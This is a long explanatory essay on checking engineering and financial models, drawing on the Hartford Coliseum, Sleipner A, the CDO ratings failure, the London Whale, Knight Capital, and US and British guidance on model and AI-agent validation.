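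The calculation takes minutes, but it helps only if the engineer enters the right length. If he copies 15 feet from the analysis, the answer will be falsely reassuring. To find the right length, he has to check the drawings for what stops the bar in each direction it could move.

LZA found the outer bars on the east and west faces overloaded by 852%, those on the north and south faces by 213%, and some interior bars by 72%. Inadequate bracing alone cannot explain the 852% overload, because a bar loaded exactly to its elastic limit with an unbraced length of 15 feet would be overloaded by only 300% at 30 feet. Some roof posts also rested on the middle of bars and bent them, and the frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the estimated 18.

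The engineers had plenty of warning. Their analysis predicted that the middle of the roof would sag 13 inches. Inspectors reported excessive sagging while the frame was still on the ground, and once jacks lifted it into place, it sagged twice as much as predicted. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. The frame's extra weight could explain about 28% more sag than predicted, but not the 100% observed. When brackets for the outer panels would not fit, the project manager told the subcontractor to deal with it or be responsible for the delay. A citizen later complained that the roof looked unsafe, and the engineers again reassured the city.

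The roof fell at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game beneath it. Nobody was inside. The roof was carrying 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, including the snow, about half of what it should have been able to bear.

Investigators disagreed about which part failed first. LZA blamed upper bars that bowed sideways, but the designers disputed LZA's findings. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues (1980) argued in *Torsional Buckling Study of Hartford Coliseum* that cross-shaped bars had twisted. They found that their analysis matched the snow load, the sagging during construction and the way the wreckage lay. A consultant to the architect's insurer blamed a weld that held up the scoreboard, but no other investigator agreed.

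The hand check would miss twisting, because Euler's formula covers only sideways bending. An engineer who used the correct 30 feet would still have found enough wrong to stop the project. But if Loomis and colleagues are right about the twisting, better bracing alone might not have made the roof safe, because the load that twists a thin cross-shaped bar hardly depends on its length.

### The Sleipner A platform

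Sleipner A was a gas platform for the Norwegian state oil company, Statoil. Its builder, Norwegian Contractors, designed a hollow concrete base of 24 cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. Where three cells met, their walls enclosed a small triangular space called a tricell. The tricells were open at the top, so seawater filled them and pressed on their walls. Thicker walls might have made the base too heavy to float properly, so the designers worked with low safety margins. They specified outer walls of 490 millimetres instead of 500.

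The computer model divided the structure into 23,000 elements, which left only a few across each tricell wall. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructs how that happened from internal reports and interviews. The designers found the tricell walls too long for their thickness and shortened them by filling in the sharp corners with concrete. This reduced the elements across each wall from six to four. Some elements were also skewed, with corners 13 and 26 degrees away from a right angle. An outside verifier, Veritec, raised concerns about irregular elements. The team reviewed them but kept the skewed ones in the tricells because a handbook for the software accepted angles up to 45 degrees and an earlier platform had used similar shapes.

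*Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that Statoil's investigators found an error in the analysis of shear forces, which tend to make one part of a wall slide past the next. The analysis had put these forces at only 53% of the correct value where the wall failed. NAFEMS later modelled a tricell with similarly coarse, distorted elements. Its shear figure was 48% out at the point inside the element where the program calculates stress, and 62% out if an engineer took that figure as the value at the end of the wall.

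A hand calculation would have given the right answer. Each tricell wall spans between two corners like a beam, so by symmetry each end carries half the total pressure:

V = ps/2

Here p is the pressure and s is the span, which is 5 metres in NAFEMS's simplified geometry. At a depth of 65 metres, the seawater pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so each end of a strip one metre high carries about 1,600 kilonewtons. An analysis that found 53% of this would give about 850 kilonewtons. The engineers checked some places by hand, but they relied on the software to identify the critical ones. It missed the ends of the tricell walls because it had underestimated the shear there.

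The reinforcement was also inadequate. Stirrups, steel bars that tie the two faces of a wall together, stopped just below where the wall failed. A bar about a metre long, with a plate at each end, ran across each corner of the tricell. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, calculated that the wall could have resisted another 20 metres of water if the stirrups had continued upwards or these bars had been half a metre longer. Wackers reports that the firms rejected a proposal during the design to put a minimum amount of steel at every level, and gives cost, weight and confidence in the software as reasons.

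On 23 August 1991, workers were lowering the base of the Sleipner A platform into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck. They heard a loud bang, and water poured into a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. According to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, all 22 people on board got off unhurt. The base sank within 18 minutes and broke up on the way down. The total loss was about $700 million.

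The platform's structural engineers then hired Collins and Vecchio, whose software modelled the cracking of reinforced concrete in more detail. Its first run predicted that the wall would fail under 62 metres of water, and it had actually failed under about 65. Collins and Vecchio already knew the outcome, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been. But according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder also tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause.

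Better force calculations alone might not have saved the platform. The wall needed to withstand 105 metres of water to have the intended safety margin, and the formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted that it would withstand 120. That prediction appears to have used the correct forces, and if it did, the wall would have passed the code's check. Statoil's team also concluded that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed a separate, detailed analysis.

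Wackers argues that there was "no error" by the standards of the time and that the mistakes look obvious only in hindsight. This is more convincing for the skewed elements, which the team reviewed against the guidance it had, than for the missing hand calculation, which needed only a standard textbook formula for the end of a beam. The replacement platform also weakens his argument, because the engineers designed it with slide-rule methods from twenty years earlier and had built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

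### Six checks in order

The two failures suggest a sequence of checks, each of which can find errors that others miss.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumptions | A brace or support that exists only in the model | Anything nobody thinks to write down |
| Estimate by hand | A main force that is wrong by half | Complicated local effects, or a wrong length copied from the model |
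| Check equilibrium | Missing loads, and stresses that don't balance the loads | A load that is wrong from the start |
| Refine the mesh | Elements too large to capture the stress | A missing brace, which smaller elements won't supply |
| Build a second model | One team's modelling mistakes and one program's faults | Errors in the drawings, loads or design code that both teams use |
| Measure on site | Behaviour that none of the models predicted | A sudden failure with little movement beforehand |

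The assumptions should be specific enough to check against a drawing. At Hartford, the assumption "Every upper bar has a brace at 15 feet that stops it moving both vertically and sideways" would have been false, and a reader could have seen why. The engineer should make the hand estimate before seeing the computer's answer, to avoid unconsciously adjusting the estimate to match.

Local forces can be badly wrong even when a model passes the easy check that the supports carry the whole weight of the structure. A better equilibrium check isolates one piece, such as a tricell wall, and compares the forces at its ends with the pressure on it. The result also depends on how the engineer extracts those forces. When NAFEMS added up the stresses across one section of a coarse model, it got a bending moment a third of the correct value. It recommends using the forces at the corners of the elements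 instead, because they balanced the load however large the elements were.

To refine a mesh, the engineer makes the elements smaller and repeats the analysis until the answer stops changing. In one NAFEMS test, adding up stresses came within 5% of the right answer only with 32 elements along each edge. The coarse results for the tricell were mostly too low, which is dangerous because it makes the structure look safer than it is. At a perfectly sharp corner, the calculated stress keeps rising as the elements get smaller, because in theory it is infinite.

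*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a 1997 conference paper from SINTEF, a research institute that advised Statoil's investigators, calls for software that automatically warns users about likely errors. Such a warning would help only if it had the right threshold. One set at the handbook's 45 degrees would not have flagged elements skewed by 26 degrees.

Running the same model again is not an independent check, because it repeats any errors in the model, such as a missing brace or a coarse mesh. Banks face the same problem when they validate financial models. A second team should work from the drawings, use different software and decide for itself which parts of the structure to examine. After the Sleipner A platform sank, SINTEF recalculated the shear with other programs and found that the original analysis had underestimated it by about 43%.

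Site measurements don't depend on anyone's model, but they come after most of the money has been spent. The engineer should decide beforehand what measurement would stop the work. For a predicted sag of 13 inches, the engineer might investigate anything above 15 inches and forbid further loading above 18. These limits are illustrative, but at Hartford a limit set in advance would have made the sag of about 26 inches harder to dismiss.

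### Who answers for the calculation

In the United States, a licensed engineer seals the final drawings and calculations for a structure to confirm that he did the work or was in "responsible charge" of it, meaning that he directed it and used his own judgement. He can't transfer that duty to a program or its vendor. The parties in the Hartford collapse case settled out of court after six years, so the case set no legal precedent on relying on software. Hoke (2020), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), treats the collapse as a failure of competence. In her view, the engineers did not know enough about the program to judge whether it suited the roof or whether its results were valid, and did not ask anyone who did.

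The more harm a failure could do, the more independent the check should be. The 2002 edition of EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, recommends three levels of checking. Designers may check their own work on a low-risk structure such as a farm building. Someone else in the organisation should check the design of an ordinary office block, and a separate organisation should check the design of a grandstand or concert hall, where a collapse could kill many people. An arena like Hartford's would belong in the last group. According to Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, the city required independent reviews of large private projects but did not have one done for this arena, which it owned.

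An outside verifier may still miss an error if it only reviews the designer's work. Sleipner had an outside verifier and a formal quality assurance system, but Statoil's team found few independent evaluations of the results. To limit automation bias, the verifier should calculate its own figures for the most critical parts before it sees the designer's.

### Language models as structural engineers

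Engineering institutions apply the same principle to AI. ASCE's policy statement on AI and engineering responsibility holds that AI cannot be accountable for a project or replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered the case of an engineer who had used AI to help draft design documents and reviewed them only superficially (Case 24-02). The board found that he had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI. Neither body says how much checking is enough, so the six steps above are still needed.

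Tests of language models on structural calculations have used fairly simple problems. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Llama-3.3 70B repeatedly on eight beam problems. The model seemed to understand the mechanics but did not calculate reliably enough for engineering use. When an agent wrote code to do the analysis instead, accuracy exceeded 99%. In *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis* (2025), models wrote Python code to analyse two-dimensional frames from written descriptions. GPT-4o got all of them right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 80%.

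These models are old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But if a building needs 200 such calculations, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is still about 87%.

The test problems are also easier than design work because somebody has already idealised the structure. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) uses 20 frames of different shapes but gives them all consistent supports and loads. A language model could score 100% on problems like these without showing that it can idealise a structure correctly. At Hartford the designers' idealisation was wrong, and a model given their description of the roof, with a brace every 15 feet, could have analysed it perfectly and still passed it as safe. A more useful test would give the model the construction drawings and have it identify which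 of the assumed braces would work.

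## Validating a financial model before and during use

An engineer can check the computed force on the end of a wall against a hand calculation because that force has one right answer. A bank's models mostly estimate things that haven't happened yet, such as how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose tomorrow, so nobody knows the right answer when the bank adopts the model. Banks therefore rely on model validation, which they have to continue for as long as they use the model.

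### What validators do

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Its predecessor, SR 11-7 (2011), divided validation into the same three parts.

Validators judge a model's conceptual soundness by examining its assumptions, data and construction, along with the developer's own tests. For example, they would ask whether a loan model built on data from accepted borrowers also works for the people the bank refused. They can do this review before the model has produced any results.

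Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 should default. Sixty defaults would be strong evidence against the model if the borrowers defaulted independently of one another, but weaker evidence if a recession hit them all at once.

Ongoing monitoring tests whether the model still suits the bank's products, customers and markets. Defaults can take years to appear, so monitoring can't rely on outcomes alone.

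Validation depends on effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. If reviewers lack standing, even their sound findings may be ignored.

### From a correlation to a credit rating

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors the right to the payments. They divided each pool into tranches. Junior tranches absorbed the first losses, and senior tranches lost money only after the junior ones were exhausted. Banks then bought many of the lower-rated tranches and repackaged them as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which had tranches of their own.

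Credit rating agencies graded the tranches, with AAA as the safest grade. A senior tranche's risk depends heavily on whether borrowers default together, so the agencies needed an assumption about correlation. For CDOs, they used simulations related to the Gaussian copula, a method that Li (2000) applied to credit in *On Default Correlation*. The simplest version has one common factor and gives each loan a score:

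X = √ρ·M + √(1 − ρ)·Z

M is the state of the economy, which all the loans share, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much X depends on the economy. A borrower defaults if X falls below a cutoff c, which the modeller sets to give the right overall default rate. For a 10% default rate, c is −1.28.

In a given state of the economy, each loan's chance of default is:

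p(M) = Φ((c − √ρ·M) / √(1 − ρ))

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in the brackets. Once M is fixed, the loans default independently, so the binomial formula gives the probability of a given number of defaults. Averaging over every possible M gives the tranche's risk.

Suppose a pool has ten equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default and no recovery after default. The junior tranche absorbs the first three defaults, and the senior tranche absorbs the rest. With a correlation of 0.2, each loan has a 7.6% chance of default in an average economy (M = 0) and a 33% chance in a very bad one (M = −2), where the senior tranche has a 44% chance of a loss. With a correlation of 0.5, each loan's chance of default is 3.5% in the average economy and 57% in the bad one, where the senior tranche has a 92% chance of a loss.

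| Correlation | Average number of defaults | Chance of no defaults | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 35% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 46% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 9.1% |

Average losses are the same in every row. Correlation concentrates defaults in a few very bad periods, which benefits junior investors and harms senior ones. A lender that looked only at average losses would not notice this effect.

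A larger pool doesn't remove the risk of many loans defaulting together, because they all share the same economy. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance that more than 30% default stays at about 3.5% however many loans the bank adds to a pool of thousands. If the loans were independent, that chance would be practically zero.

The assumed default rate mattered as well as the correlation. If the ten loans are independent but each has a 20% chance of default instead of 10%, the senior tranche's risk rises from 1.3% to 12%, a larger increase than a correlation of 0.5 produces. Some of the blame placed on the copula therefore belongs to the people who estimated the default rates.

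### The evidence behind the ratings

Credit rating agencies had little data to estimate how often mortgage securities would fail together. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), Moody's acknowledged that it lacked the default data to measure this correlation directly, so its analysts relied on judgement. Its later estimates used data from about twenty years in which house prices had mostly risen and few borrowers had fallen behind on their payments.

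Twenty years of records on millions of mortgages provide closer to twenty observations than millions for estimating the correlation between loans, because every loan in a given year shared the same national economy. If house prices did not fall nationally in any of those years, the records cannot show the effect of such a fall.

Moody's had a separate model for the mortgage pools themselves, and it gave little weight to a sharp national fall in house prices. The commission also found that Moody's had no model specifically for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, until late 2006. By then it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

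In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. Rating agencies also gave AAA ratings to about 80% of the tranches of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), although the CDOs were built mostly from lower-rated mortgage securities. The agencies assumed that these securities were diverse enough to limit losses, but they all depended on the same housing market.

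Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch while the ratings were collapsing. Their *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations of Select Credit Rating Agencies* (2008) describes weaknesses in every part of validation:

- The agencies did not verify the loan data that banks gave them, and no rule required them to.
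- Ratings committees sometimes replaced a model's loss estimate with another figure without recording why.
- Monitoring of existing ratings was less thorough than the work on new ones, partly for lack of staff.
- An analyst at one agency complained that its model missed half of a deal's risk, but expected the agency to rate it anyway.

The last item shows a lack of effective challenge, since the analyst knew about the problem but couldn't stop the rating. The agencies also had a reason not to listen, because the firms selling the securities paid for the ratings.

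Investors also over-trusted the ratings. The commission concluded that many relied on them blindly, but also that regulation required some to use them. From 2001, US rules required a bank to hold about $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary mortgages but only $1.60 against $100 of AAA-rated mortgage securities, so even a bank that distrusted the rating gained from accepting it. Four of the commission's ten members dissented from its report, though three of them also listed credit rating failures among the essential causes of the crisis.

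### The London Whale

In 2012 the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up such large positions that others in the market called one of its traders the London Whale. The fullest accounts are the bank's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

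The bank limited the CIO's risk partly through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. A portfolio with a one-day 95% VaR of $100 million has an estimated 5% chance of losing more than that in a day, but VaR does not estimate how much more.

In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new model, and its reported VaR immediately fell by about half, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. This put the CIO back within its limit, although it had not sold anything.

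A quantitative analyst in the CIO had developed the model at the traders' request. The CIO believed the old model overstated its risk, so wanting a new one was not in itself improper. But the analyst had never built a VaR model before, and the limit was supposed to restrain the same people who wanted the lower figure. Forensic Legibility, an unsigned website of case studies, argues that the bank examined whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to who had proposed it.

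The bank's separate Model Review Group approved the model after limited testing. The task force found that the CIO lacked the data for a fuller backtest, which compares a model's past estimates with actual results. The reviewers also knew that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data between them. They approved it on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, but the CIO never finished doing so. The CIO had pressed for a quick decision, and the task force concluded that the reviewers probably hurried and may have been more willing to overlook such flaws.

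One of the spreadsheets contained a mistake in a simple formula. To calculate how much a rate had changed, it subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided by their sum, when the analyst had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 102, the correct calculation is 2 ÷ 101, or about 2%, but the spreadsheet calculated 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%. Halving every change made the market look half as volatile and reduced the VaR. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treats this as an example of a very common spreadsheet problem, in which users can introduce errors whenever they enter data or edit formulas.

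Nobody knows how much of the fall in VaR came from the formula error. The task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument. The error was also harder to notice because the new model was expected to give a lower figure, whereas the CIO would surely have looked for a bug if the VaR had doubled.

In May the bank found that the CIO had not implemented the model properly and returned to the old one. Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012) quotes the *Financial Times* as reporting that the bank restated the CIO's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio had roughly tripled during that quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

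The Senate investigators described the model as untested, error-prone and dependent on daily manual uploads. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of their report, says JPMorgan's main regulator called the bank's implementation of the model "shocking" and "absolutely unacceptable".

A correct VaR might not have prevented the losses. The task force listed the model's approval as only one of five main failings, along with poor decisions by the traders, weak oversight, an understaffed risk function and limits that were too broad. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's models estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion, but a CIO risk manager dismissed the estimate. One loss of about that size can't show that the model was correct, though Insider Monkey's summary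 says it was, because the model estimated the loss in an extremely bad year. The CIO should still have investigated why one measure of its risk had risen sharply while another had halved.

JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the results of the bank's reviews, describes changes to its model governance. A committee of the bank's board also asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and clearer expectations about the ability, stature and independence of risk staff. These requests are close to the requirements of effective challenge. The Model Review Group had been formally separate from the CIO but was not strong enough to make the CIO wait.

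Two simple checks could have helped. A reviewer could have entered 100 and 102 into the spreadsheet and compared the result with the expected 2%. The bank could also have run both models for several months and applied the limit to the higher figure until someone explained the difference.

### Backtesting a value-at-risk model

A VaR backtest counts exceptions, the days on which the loss was larger than the VaR. If a 99% VaR model is right, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, so 250 trading days (about a year) should produce 2.5 on average. If exceptions are independent, the chance of exactly k of them is:

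P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, the chances of zero to four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so the chance of five or more exceptions is 10.8%. The chance of ten or more is about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

In 1996, international bank supervisors used these probabilities to set three zones for banks: green for up to four exceptions, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. A yellow result is a reason to investigate and usually to require more capital. It doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since among 20 banks with perfect models, about two would get five or more exceptions in a year.

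Passing the test is also weak evidence that the model is right. If losses exceed the VaR on 3% of days (a true coverage of 97%), the model still has a 12.8% chance of four or fewer exceptions, which is a green result. If losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days, twice the predicted rate, that chance rises to 44%.

| True coverage | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of four or fewer | Chance of five or more |
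|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 87.2% |

A large error is much easier to detect. If daily results follow a normal distribution and a bank mistakenly halves a correct 99% VaR, losses will exceed it on about 12% of days, or about 31 times a year. Halving a 95% VaR, the measure JPMorgan published, would raise the share of days when losses exceed it from 5% to about 20%. A proper backtest should therefore have caught an error as large as the London Whale's before the model went into use.

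After that, the backtest would have depended on accurate daily results. The Senate investigators found that the traders had valued their positions at prices that hid losses, and a loss missing from the accounts can't count as an exception.

The timing of exceptions also matters, because the test assumes they are independent. Five exceptions scattered over a year may be bad luck, but five in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become more volatile. Counting exceptions ignores their size too, so a model with four exceptions passes whether the losses were just above the VaR or large enough that they could bankrupt the firm.

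Mortgage ratings are much harder to backtest than VaR models. A VaR model makes 250 predictions a year, and each can be checked the next day. A rating covers years, and all the ratings in a market may prove right or wrong together, depending on house prices. Validators of a rating model therefore have to put more weight on conceptual soundness and on asking what would happen in conditions that the data do not include.

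### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but gives banks much more freedom in how they apply them.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) gives the previous figure as $1 billion. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or have unusual activities. It is not binding, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

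SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as in spreadsheets, and deterministic software that doesn't apply such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI. Some of the failures and examples discussed so far would fall outside this definition.

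| System | Does it count as a model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copula models for rating CDOs | Yes | They produce complex statistical estimates. But rating agencies aren't banks, so the guidance would reach only a bank's own use of such models. |
| JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model | Yes | It estimated losses statistically. |
| The spreadsheet formula that divided by a sum | Unclear | It was part of a model, but it was also simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet. |
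| The order router with which the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the market in 2012 | No | It was deterministic software. |
| The hypothetical agent that pays suppliers | No | It is agentic AI. |

The third case is best read as showing that validators should check the spreadsheet, because the model could not run without it. Under SR 26-2, validators should assess a model's construction, and dividing by the wrong number is a construction fault. A bank might still list its spreadsheets separately and drop them from its model inventory. Orrick expects the narrower definition to let banks remove some spreadsheet calculations from full model risk management.

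SR 26-2 also has less detail on the problems that the London Whale exposed. Orrick notes that the agencies dropped detailed discussions of VaR backtesting and checking computer code. They also put less emphasis on validators' independence, and now judge validation based on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's experience supports part of this change, because having a separate review group did not prevent its trading loss. But the group gave way to pressure from the business it was reviewing, which is a reason to make reviewers more independent.

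The guidance accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may have to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The CIO's need was urgent only because it had exceeded its risk limit, and a bank should not relax the test for that reason.

### Whether the exclusions are justified

The argument for a risk-based approach is that validators' time is limited. If a bank has 1,000 models and enough staff to examine 200 of them thoroughly each year, requiring an annual review of all 1,000 will produce many shallow reviews. The bank would do better to examine the models whose errors could ruin it and monitor the rest less closely. Under SR 26-2, a bank does this by rating each model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much of the business relies on it.

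Orrick reports complaints that supervisors and banks had applied the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin issued with the new guidance, cites the agency's earlier clarification that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. In its announcement, the OCC (2026) described the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

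These are good reasons to spend less time on harmless models, but not to exclude a system because it is simple or new. Knight's router was simple enough to fall outside the definition and could still send orders. Materiality would have been a better test for what to include, but SR 26-2 applies it only to systems that already count as models.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Detailed rules might date quickly for that reason, but novelty also makes a system's errors harder to predict. The guidance tells banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for anything it leaves out. Stanley (2026) makes the same point in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, while American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes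 the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. Harker (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use.

Britain uses a wider definition of a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, set it out in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The definition includes methods based on mathematical theories and allows qualitative inputs and outputs, so a language model that reads loan applications and writes an assessment would seem to fit. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant principles to complex deterministic rules that materially affect decisions, which could cover some of the software that SR 26-2 excludes. Independent validation remains one of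 the five principles in SS1/23, and the PRA expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

SS1/23 covers more kinds of system, but it applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. A small British lender with a risky credit model may therefore fall outside it. No study has yet compared losses under the two approaches, and SS1/23 is too recent for its effect on rare failures to be visible.

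### Supervisors and AI agents

US supervisors did not ignore AI agents after excluding them from SR 26-2. By June 2026 they had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The questions had become more specific by October. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, lists what the three agencies wanted to know:

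- what limits a bank places on its agents, and what stops them from exceeding their authority
- how the bank monitors and approves their actions, and whether people remain involved in key decisions
- whether it can trace and audit what an agent decided
- how it can shut an agent down

The sources said that the agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. It calls these technologies "super intelligence", the term an executive order adopted in place of "artificial intelligence". The framework's sixteen components include permitted uses, human oversight, testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal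 bank regulator.

The OCC bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. This is a better principle than the definition in SR 26-2, which counts a system as a model only if it is complex.

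The framework fills part of the gap, but only for banks that the OCC supervises. It creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, and Mayer Brown notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Its effect will depend on how hard examiners press banks to follow it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally.

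A bank can apply the three parts of validation to an agent without waiting for a rule. For the supplier-payment agent, validators would first examine what information it uses and whether it could recognise a forged invoice. They could then test it on 1,000 past invoices for which they know the right action. Even if it made no mistakes, they could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 0.3%, which at 10,000 invoices a month could still mean up to 30 wrong payments. The figure also assumes that future invoices will resemble the old ones, and a thief will try to submit one that does not. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model, the bank should repeat the test, because the earlier results came from a different system.

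## Reviewing software changes before release

Any change to an automated system, including replacing its language model, can introduce a new fault or activate one that has sat harmlessly in the program for years. Firms guard against this by having a second person review each change, installing it on a few machines before the rest, and keeping a way to undo it. The trading firm Knight Capital installed its new software in stages in 2012 but still lost more than $460 million.

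### Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges. The fullest account of the router's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order in the SEC's case against the firm.

The fault began with Power Peg, a feature that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to add up the shares traded for each parent order and stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards, so nobody noticed that it would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

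In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace an old feature called Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with the flag set to "yes" would therefore start the new feature on an updated server and Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

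From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for releasing code.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

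When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete, because the part of Knight's system that recorded completed orders did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

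Senior staff saw on PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring screen, that large positions were building up. PMON could not block orders, gave no automatic warnings and did not display limits, so whoever was watching had to know the limits already. Its figures also lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. The account also held positions from several other sources, which made it hard to see where the new ones came from.

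Knight had no procedure for an incident like this and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers started Power Peg too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

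A staged release tests new code only on the machines that have it, so it could not have revealed this fault, which was on the one server the update had missed. The exchange's programme also didn't begin until 1 August, so the updated servers had presumably received no orders that used the new feature during staging. A check that all eight servers held the same code could have found the missed one before the market opened. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the disabled counter.

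The servers also need to match the version the firm approved, not just one another. After the attempted repair, all eight Knight servers were running the same wrong version.

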